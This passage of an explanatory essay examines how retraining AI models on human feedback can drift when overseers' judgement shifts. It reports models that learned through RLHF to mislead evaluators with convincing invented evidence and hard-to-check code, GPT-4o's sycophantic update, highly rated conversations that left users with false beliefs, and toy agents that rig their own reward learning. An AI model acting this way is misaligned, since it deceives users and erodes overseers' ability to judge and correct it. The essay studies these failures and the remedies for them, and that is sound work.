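Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as AI models improved. A model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. But the average strength of the models rose almost in a straight line over time, so the study cannot separate the effect of model strength from that of anything else that grew steadily. It also doesn't show whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely and noticed more flaws.

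These voters moved in the opposite direction from the GitHub reviewers, who approved more of the agents' work over time and probably checked it less. The setting may explain the difference. Arena's visitors come to judge, don't know which model they are judging, and lose nothing by rejecting both answers, while a reviewer who rejects a code change usually has more work to do as a result.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. Chen and colleagues worked out which model was stronger from the votes themselves. If voters had always overrated confident answers, models that gave such answers would count as stronger and would keep winning. The flat trend in 2024 shows that voters were consistent. That is reassuring evidence that their values weren't shifting, but it doesn't rule out errors they shared from the start.

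### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Ratings can also change when nobody has become stricter or changed their values. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas written by an AI and one written by a person, which was the same both times. The researchers didn't know that it would be repeated.

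The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). This change was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the researchers became more lenient as a group. It does show that individual ratings were unstable. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. By the study's estimate, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise.

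The researchers' values seemed steadier. They also rated each idea on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and how easily someone could carry it out, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much these criteria counted toward the overall score. This is the most direct evidence here about whether people's values shift, but it covers only a small group over a few weeks, so it could easily miss a modest change.

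Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the rating of the unchanged human-written idea had also risen, by 0.44 points, so the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea from their ratings of the new AI ideas. After this adjustment, the difference between the new and old ideas was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

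That interval includes the original gain of 0.29, so the tuning may still have helped. The correction adds a lot of noise because it relies on one repeated idea per person. The average change in that idea's rating has a standard error of about 0.28 points, nearly as large as the gain. The correction also assumes that people's ratings of AI-written ideas drifted by the same amount as their ratings of a human-written one. The safer conclusion is that a developer needs many repeated items to credit a small rise in ratings to the model.

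Some overseers may have no settled values to shift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer that changes its raters between rounds could therefore see an apparent shift in values even if no individual rater has changed.

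### Retraining on a changed standard

Greater strictness leaves a ranking intact only if people judge all the outputs at about the same time. In a retraining loop, they judge each round's outputs after the last round's. Suppose overseers accept 80% of an assistant's answers in January. By August the developer has a better version, and the overseers would have accepted 85% of its answers by their January standard. If they have become 14 points stricter since January, roughly as the Arena voters did in 2024, they accept only 71%, so the better version looks worse than the old one.

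A reward model trained on labels pooled from several rounds would learn this mistake and prefer the older style of answer. Using only the latest round avoids that, but overseers' strictness still matters if the reward depends on a fixed cut-off, such as the 25% acceptance rate in Cursor's simplified scoring rule. Stricter programmers would then teach the model to make fewer suggestions, even if the suggestions were as good as before.

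Developers can correct for much of this by having overseers judge some unchanged outputs alongside the new ones. If the overseers in the example judged the January answers again in August, they would accept 66%, and the developer could add the missing 14 points back to the new version's score.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 18 models. For each one, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that saved answers would work better than unchanged models, because an unchanged model still receives new prompts. The correction puts both versions on the same scale, but it doesn't show whether the January or the August standard is better.

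Comparing answers avoids the problem more simply, because a stricter overseer marks down both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on comparisons, so it has some protection. But a change that favours one kind of answer would still affect the comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, describes how a lasting change in raters' state, shaped by their working conditions, could affect which answers they choose. A reward model trained on those choices would learn the change as if it reflected quality, and optimising another model against that reward model could amplify the distortion.

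Errors that overseers adopt from the model would be hardest to find if most overseers shared them. In an invented example, overseers choose between a sound answer and one with the model's usual flaw. They choose the sound answer 80% of the time if they recognise the flaw and 20% of the time if they have adopted the error.

| Overseers who have adopted the error | Votes for the sound answer | How often two overseers agree |
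|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% |
| 25% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 35% | 55% |
| 100% | 20% | 68% |

A developer who checks quality by whether overseers agree would notice a problem while only some of them had adopted the error, but not once they all had. In the tissue experiments, people who had used the AI without a warning repeated its errors on 18% to 33% of the affected images after it was removed. If overseers adopted errors at similar rates, the sound answer would still lead, though by less. But the participants had used the AI on only 40 to 60 images, and they had a clear rule to check it against, which overseers of real assistants often lack.

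An overall measure of preferences could easily miss an error of this kind. Suppose 2% of the comparisons on a platform like Arena involved the flaw, and the stronger model gave the sound answer each time. If every voter adopted the error, the stronger model's share of the votes in those comparisons would drop from 80% to 20%, but its overall share would fall by only 1.2 points. That is within the margin of error of the 2024 result. Retraining on those votes would still reward the flaw whenever it came up.

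## Is this simply Goodhart's law?

It is partly Goodhart's law. At an uninformative stable point, training for approval has weakened the link between approval and true quality, as the law predicts. But in the usual case, the measure stays fixed while a model learns to exploit it, and a careful judge can still see where approval and quality differ. In a retraining loop, the judge may have changed too. The experiments and incidents that people usually cite as evidence mostly involve a fixed measure.

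### Four ways a measure can fail

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. All four can occur in training on human feedback.

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest-scoring outputs also favors those that raters scored too high by chance. Suppose the quality of a model's answers and the errors in raters' scores both follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. Training on these scores still improves the model, though by less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because a developer who knows how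 noisy the ratings are can discount the high ones.

In the extremal variant, training pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between feedback and quality no longer holds. Raters may be right to prefer a 200-word answer to a 50-word one, but a reward model that learns from such comparisons that longer is better will also prefer a 2,000-word answer that readers would find too long. This is harder to anticipate because the reward appears to track quality until outputs leave the familiar range.

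In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the developer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and quality. Readers trust answers with citations because a writer who cites a source has usually read it, but training a model to add citations can produce the citations without the reading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the difference between looking sourced and being sourced shows up only when someone checks, and that the collection of preference data skips this laborious step.

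In the adversarial variant, the link breaks because another agent pursues its own goal. This variant includes cases where a reward backfires, which Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Composer's broken tool calls, described earlier, were a cobra effect because the scoring let the model avoid penalties without writing working code.

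El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising a measure may be useless for the true goal or may damage it, depending on how common very large errors in the measure are. For example, if ratings never miss the true quality by more than half a point, the top-rated answer is at most one point worse than the best answer. But suppose one answer in 10,000 is terrible and overrated by 20 points. A model that picks the best-rated of ten answers has a 0.1% chance of seeing one of these, while a model that searches through 100,000 answers will almost certainly find one and choose it.

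### When the careful judgement has moved too

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but the windmills change the wind. Similarly, a deployed assistant changes the reviewers whose verdicts the developer will train it on.

But the windmill builder can measure the wind again, since windmills don't affect the wind gauge. In the retraining loop, the overseers do the measuring, and the loop affects their judgment. Campbell's law, a related law that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, comes closer to this. It holds that heavy use of a social indicator tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In the retraining loop, the distorted process is the overseers' own monitoring.

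The following table shows how overseers might judge an unsound answer in four situations. The last column is the uninfluenced baseline.

| Situation | Quick verdict at first | Quick verdict now | Careful verdict now | Careful verdict without the model's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model exploits a fixed weakness | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| Overseers check less | reject | approve | reject | reject |
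| Overseers have adopted the error | reject | approve | approve | reject |
| Overseers always had this bias | approve | approve | approve | approve |

If the same people took a slow second look, they would notice the problem in the first two situations but not in the third. If overseers always had the bias, even people the model has not influenced would approve, so the uninfluenced baseline also differs from true quality.

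The measure can also decay without any exploitation. If a company deploys one model for a year without retraining it, reviewers may still get used to the model and check less, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do within a single session. If the company then starts training on their approvals, those approvals are already a poor measure of quality before the first round of optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes, so this loss of scrutiny is not one, but it leaves the feedback much easier to exploit.

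### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave an early demonstration with human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks where they could check the answers independently. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct judgements.

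For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
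|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were only slightly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

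The model's outputs became harder to judge after training, and the evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

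Wen and colleagues call this a consequence of Goodhart's law, and it belongs in the first row of the table above. The evaluators' standards didn't change, and people without a time limit had already established the correct answers. The experiment also had only one round of training, so nobody retrained the model on the misled evaluators' verdicts.

Part of the result may also come from flaws in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so training could reward answers only for sounding right.

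Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but left out part of the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward model.

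The programming result seems sturdier. The code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a second version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues argue that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage is a realistic stand-in for people who have no time to read it.

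That defence is partly persuasive, since overseers of real assistants often can't check everything. But it means the study shows what happens when feedback contains almost no information about correctness, which is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the reward model usually has access to what it is judging. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already caused this in commercial products.

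### When users like the wrong thing

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

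In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering answer scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one-third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise w from 0 to 0.4.

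Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

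This was again a fixed weakness, since users tend to rate agreeable answers higher whichever model gives them. The testers could sense the problem because their judgement still differed from the ratings, and two days of wider use were enough to convince the company. The change was also sudden. If the same shift had come in fifty small steps, testers might have got used to each one before the next, though this is a guess and the episode provides no evidence for or against it.

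Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to a case where the judgement itself has changed. They looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could "disempower" users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025.

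In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of risk.

When harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Conversations in which the user sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it were usually rated below average, while those in which the user came to believe something false were still rated above average. In most cases where users had acted on a false belief, they expressed continued belief rather than regret. People can give a conversation a lower rating for a harm they notice, but a user who has accepted a false belief has no reason to.

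This doesn't show that the conversations changed the users' standards. Many of these users already held the belief when they asked Claude to confirm it, and they may have enjoyed the confirmation from the start. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had a standard Anthropic reward model choose among them. The share of disempowering answers it chose changed little when it had more answers to choose from. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it favoured disempowering ones less than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

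### Alignment collapse, step by step

All of these cases involve a single round of training or a single release. Gauthier and colleagues study what happens when the developer keeps going. The failure they call "alignment collapse", mentioned earlier, works like this:

1. The main model writes answers, and a judge says which are better.
2. The developer retrains the reward model on those verdicts.
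3. The developer trains the main model to score well with the reward model, treating the reward model as fixed. The main model moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.
4. Those answers become the data for the next reward model. If it can't represent what the judge cares about, it may fit the new answers in a way that leaves its errors in place or makes them worse, and the main model exploits them again.

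The main model therefore determines the data that will shape its future rewards, but ordinary training does not account for this. In one of the paper's simulations with a known best possible answer, ordinary training first moved towards that answer and then drifted away from it.

Gauthier and colleagues worked out what the main model would maximise if its training took this influence into account. They call it the effective reward:

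effective reward of y = r(y) + g · I(y).

The score that the reward model gives answer y is r(y). The influence of y, written I(y), is how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction in which shifting those parameters raises the main model's scores the most. The product g · I(y) therefore estimates how much producing y now would raise the main model's scores after the next retraining.

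Computing this exactly is too expensive for a large model, so they replace the second term with a simpler one:

−(r(y) − U(y)) × s(y),

where U(y) is the true quality of y and s(y) measures how strongly the score of y responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates an answer, retraining on that answer will lower its score, so the correction is negative. If the reward model underrates it, the correction is positive. For example, if s is 0.5, an answer that scores 9 but deserves 5 drops to 7, below a sound answer that scores 8 and deserves 8.

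In practice, a developer doesn't know U, so the paper also tests a "lookahead" version that compares two successive reward models. If an answer's score fell after the last retraining, the reward model had probably been overrating it, and the correction lowers the score further. If the score rose, the correction raises it.

They tested both versions over 500 rounds on a language model with about a billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, a larger model then compared the results with those of ordinary training.

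| Version | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge's verdicts in the correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

The first version clearly helped. The lookahead version, the one a developer could realistically use, helped only a little and lost to the first version by 446 to 232 in a direct comparison.

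### What the correction rewards if the judge can change

The judge in the language-model experiment was a small language model that stayed fixed throughout. The "true quality" in the correction was therefore this judge's verdict, and nothing the main model did could change it. Human overseers would be different, and although Gauthier and colleagues don't examine that case, their formulas show what to expect.

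In the first version of the correction, the judge's verdict stands in for U. Suppose the main model often makes a certain mistake, and the judge gradually comes to accept it. With s at 0.5 again, the scores might be:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Judge's verdict | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Flawed, judge recognises the mistake | 9 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
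| Flawed, judge has adopted the mistake | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Once the judge makes the same mistake as the reward model, the penalty disappears and the flawed answer wins. The correction compares the reward model with the judge, so it can't detect an error they share.

The lookahead version could do worse. Suppose overseers are slowly growing fonder of confident summaries, so each new reward model scores them higher than the last. The correction adds a bonus for that rise, as if the reward model had been underrating them. If a summary's score rises from 6 to 6.5 and the correction has a weight of 4, its corrected score is 8.5, which beats a plain answer that stays at 8. The correction therefore unintentionally speeds up the drift.

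The effective reward includes an answer's effect on the reward model but treats the judge's verdicts as fixed. If they aren't fixed, a training method with complete foresight would add a third term to the objective, for how much an answer changes the judge's future verdicts. Answers that make the judge easier to please would then earn a bonus, just as the performative optimum favours models that make their own data easier to fit. This is the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. A developer could keep the first version of the correction safe by taking its verdicts from people who have had little contact with the model, but would need such people in every round.

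### New feedback can correct old errors

There is also good evidence that retraining reduces exploitation. A reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Once the main model moves towards such answers, new feedback covers them, and the next reward model learns that they are bad.

In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment with a fixed judge, pushing the main model too far from its starting point in the first round made its answers so much worse that the judge's average score turned negative. By the fourth round, the model could move just as far and its average score stayed positive. A small amount of exploitation remained in every training setup the researchers tried.

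Two choices mattered most. Training each reward model on the feedback from all rounds worked better than using only the latest feedback, and restarting the main model from the same original version each round was safer than continuing from the last one. When the researchers continued from the last version, a model that had exploited its reward model in the second round never recovered, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

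These results seem to conflict with alignment collapse, but the set-ups differ. Wolf and colleagues pooled all the feedback in their best method, whereas Gauthier and colleagues kept only the 50 most recent answers in the simulation where ordinary training drifted away. Collapse was also more likely when the reward model was too simple. Together, the studies suggest that retraining corrects errors when the reward model has enough capacity and enough varied data, provided the judge stays fixed, as it did in both.

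If the overseers' judgment also shifts, how much of an error gets corrected depends on how fast they shift compared with the reward model. In a simple model, the reward model at first fully accepts a flaw that the overseers fully reject. Each retraining moves the reward model half of the way towards the overseers' current judgment. Meanwhile, seeing outputs with the flaw moves the overseers some share d of the way towards the reward model's judgment. The two converge with d/(d + 0.5) of the original error remaining.

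| Overseers' move each round (d) | Gap between reward model and overseers after four rounds | Share of the error that remains in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |

Retraining removes the whole error if the overseers' standards stay fixed, and it should remove most of it if those standards change much more slowly than the reward model learns. The numbers are invented, but the middle column shows a problem that doesn't depend on them. The reward model comes to agree with the overseers faster when their standards are also moving towards it, so a developer who measures success by that agreement would rate the last row best.

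Frequent retraining should help if overseers still notice flaws, because it gives them less time to get used to a flaw before the developer removes it. A flaw they approve without looking will survive any number of rounds. If overseers check as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, many flaws could survive this way, at least until they cause a visible failure.

Pooling the feedback from all rounds can also slow the drift, because the early feedback comes from people who had seen less of the model. In the earlier example, overseers choose the sound answer 80% of the time if they recognise the model's usual flaw and 20% of the time if they have adopted it. Suppose the share who have adopted it is 0%, 20% and 40% in the first three rounds and 60% from then on. In the fourth round, only 44% of the latest votes favour the sound answer, so a reward model trained on those alone would score the flawed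 one higher. The sound answer still leads the pooled votes with 62%, but its lead shrinks each round and disappears in the twelfth.

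## Can the loop's own data replace an uninfluenced baseline?

The loop's own data can replace an uninfluenced baseline only under assumptions that overseers probably break. The baseline is the judgement these overseers would have given today had the model never affected them. Nobody can observe it once the model has affected them. If overseers respond to the model in the same way every round, a developer can calculate part of the baseline from successive models. But if their habits or standards change between rounds, the same data fit very different accounts of what happened.

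### Why the baseline disappears

Suppose a reviewer who has used a coding assistant for a year approves a change that hides an error message. To find out whether the assistant influenced that verdict, a developer would have to know what the reviewer would say today if they had never used it. A verdict from a year ago is an imperfect substitute, since people's views also change for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues define influence using the same comparison. Their "natural reward evolution" is the course a person's judgement would have taken had the AI system done nothing, and they count any departure from it as influence. They acknowledge that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system.

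A developer could use people who have never worked with the assistant as a control group. But that group shrinks as the assistant spreads, and the people left in it are unusual. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers (METR, 2026). In an experiment that began in August 2025, significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR concluded that its data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up.

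METR measured speed, not judgement, but a company looking for reviewers without AI habits would have to recruit from the same shrinking pool. Those reviewers may also have picked up some of the model's style from code their colleagues wrote with it.

The loop's usual figures don't reveal the problem either. In the earlier example with two stable points, retraining settled at both, and the approval rate was higher at the unsound one. Hardt's formula for the average feedback on an item, αf* + βh, with αf* as the independent part and h as the model's score, shows why more data from a stable point would not help. Suppose a loop has settled at a score of 2 for some item. Any of these overseers could have produced that result:

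| Overseers | αf* | β | Feedback when the model's score is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge entirely for themselves | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Half follow the model | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Return the model's own score | 0 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The feedback matches the model in every row, so the developer sees a stable and accurate model each time.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves more generally that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same kind of item, its data cannot separate the prediction's effect on the outcome from the effect of the item itself. Suppose an assistant labels every well-documented code change "high confidence". If reviewers approve those changes more often, they may like the documentation or they may trust the label. The data include no well-documented change with a different label, so either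 explanation fits.

They also worked out how much a developer loses by ignoring influence. When a new model replaces the one that produced the data, the extra loss grows with the square of the influence and the square of the distance between the two models' predictions. At a stable point, the two models are the same, so the extra loss is zero. A developer whose loop has settled therefore gets no warning from prediction errors, however strong the influence is.

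### Two retrainings can be enough if overseers stay the same

While the model is still changing, the developer has more to work with. Hardt shows that three successive models, meaning two retrainings, reveal both β and αf* if neither changes in the meantime. Suppose αf* is 1, β is 0.5 and the developer uses no regularisation. The method works like this:

1. The developer deploys a model that scores the item 0. The feedback averages 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the next model scores it 1.
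2. With that model in use, the feedback averages 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the next model scores it 1.5.
3. The score rose by 1 and then by 0.5. The independent part was the same in both rounds, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one model from the next. The ratio of the two rises is therefore β, which is 0.5.
4. Subtracting the influence from the second model gives αf* = 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.
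5. The stable point is αf*/(1 − β) = 1/0.5 = 2.

The developer can thus calculate the stable point without waiting for retraining to reach it. If people follow the model more on some items than on others, the method also works for each item separately, as long as that item's score is still moving. With a regularisation penalty of δ, the developer multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ to get β.

The method fails once the model has stopped changing, because both differences are then zero. It becomes unreliable well before that. In this example, the models in the tenth and eleventh rounds differ by only about 0.001, which sampling noise would easily exceed. Noise matters even early on. If the third model came out at 1.6 instead of 1.5, the developer would estimate β at 0.6 and the stable point at 2.5. A developer whose loop has already settled could create larger differences by redeploying an old version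 and retraining twice from there.

The more serious problem is that overseers may change between rounds. In the next table, one group of overseers keeps αf* = 1 and β = 0.5 in every round, while another group gradually stops judging for itself.

| Deployed model | Feedback from constant overseers | Feedback from changing overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.5 |
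| 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 1.875 | 0.125 + 1 × 1.75 = 1.875 |

Both groups produce the same models, and both loops approach a stable point of 2. A developer who applied the method would find β = 0.5 and αf* = 1 in either case, and each later model would seem to confirm those values. But by the fourth row, the changing overseers return the model's scores almost unaltered. The numbers are invented and unusually neat, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on them. Hardt notes that when the independent part or the influence varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates β without further assumptions about how they vary. If they keep varying, there may be no single stable point to calculate.

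Even if nothing changes, αf* includes overseers' lasting biases and any errors they picked up from earlier models, so it is neither true quality nor quite the uninfluenced baseline.

### Adding chance to the model's predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that random variation in a model's predictions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a review tool shows its confidence in each code change. In a set of similar changes, it shows 60% for a random half and 80% for the rest. Reviewers approve 70% of the first half and 80% of the second. Because the changes are alike, the displayed confidence must have caused the difference, and each extra point of confidence raises approval by about half a point.

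The developer has to record which label each reviewer saw, a practice that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress in their survey. The conclusion holds only for predictions within the range the developer tried, so in this example nobody would know how reviewers respond to a confidence of 10%.

Randomising the predictions isn't always necessary. If the tool shows only "safe" or "unsafe", the developer can compare changes that fell just on either side of the cut-off, since they are nearly identical apart from the label. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated influence. Giving a second model the original predictions as an input improved its forecasts for a new deployment when those predictions were randomised or took only a few values, but made the forecasts worse when the predictions had no randomness or other helpful structure.

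A bank would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment, which regulators don't permit. A developer could more easily randomise a coding assistant's confidence label, but this would measure only the label's immediate effect. The proof assumes that the model influences an outcome only through its prediction for that item, but a reviewer's habits from the past year affect the verdict whichever label appears. To measure the effect of those habits, the developer would have to choose at random who uses the assistant for months at a time and, like METR, would struggle to find people willing to go without it.

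### Objectives that leave out influence on the judge

A developer who cannot measure the baseline can still try to train a system that gains nothing by shifting overseers away from it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what to aim for while it acts. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. A child told to become a banker gets 10 points for going into banking, and a child told to become a doctor gets 1 point for going into medicine.

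Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" when the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. Such an agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. For example, if a child's mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and points are easier to earn as a banker, a child who wants as many points as possible will ask the mother, even if asking her means losing a point in either career.

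An "unriggable" process prevents this shift on average, but that is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. White and black are still each the rewarded side half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

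The strictest standard is an "uninfluenceable" process, in which the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. If two parents always agree, for instance, an agent that asks either of them learns what both think. Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process meet this standard by defining the goal counterfactually. For example, the designer could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but that wouldn't change what the person would have written.

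In a small simulated world where both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary agent avoided asking them and went for the money, because until it asked, it counted both careers as equally likely to be right. It valued this plan at 4.9 points, but the plan earned −0.1 by the parents' actual standard. The counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

For an AI assistant, the counterfactual goal would be the approval its overseers would have given if the company had never deployed it. Training on this uninfluenced baseline removes the reason to influence overseers, but somebody still has to estimate the baseline. This was simple in the simulation, where the correct answer was whatever the mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers therefore have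 to settle a lot in advance, but they retrain on fresh feedback so that they can correct mistakes later.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive differently. They call a part of the world, such as people's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate manipulation could easily harm it. Their training objective counts an action's effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

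In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, since it responds to changes it has no incentive to cause.

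They then simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user. The modified objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users always grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. This condition seems unlikely to hold for overseers. The testers who approved a dangerous command after dozens of routine ones had probably relaxed without any system aiming to relax them.

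The method also needs the missing baseline. To block effects that pass through people's preferences, a developer has to say how those preferences would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default system, using a rule for how preferences usually change, or freezing preferences at their starting values. Experiments alone cannot identify the quantity the method maximises, except for effects within a single step, so a developer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

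### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues ask what a developer should aim for even if all of this were known. They compare eight objectives that differ in which judgement counts when a person's judgement changes.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
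| Final reward | The judgement at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The judgement at the start | The system may lock in a view the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The judgement the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course |
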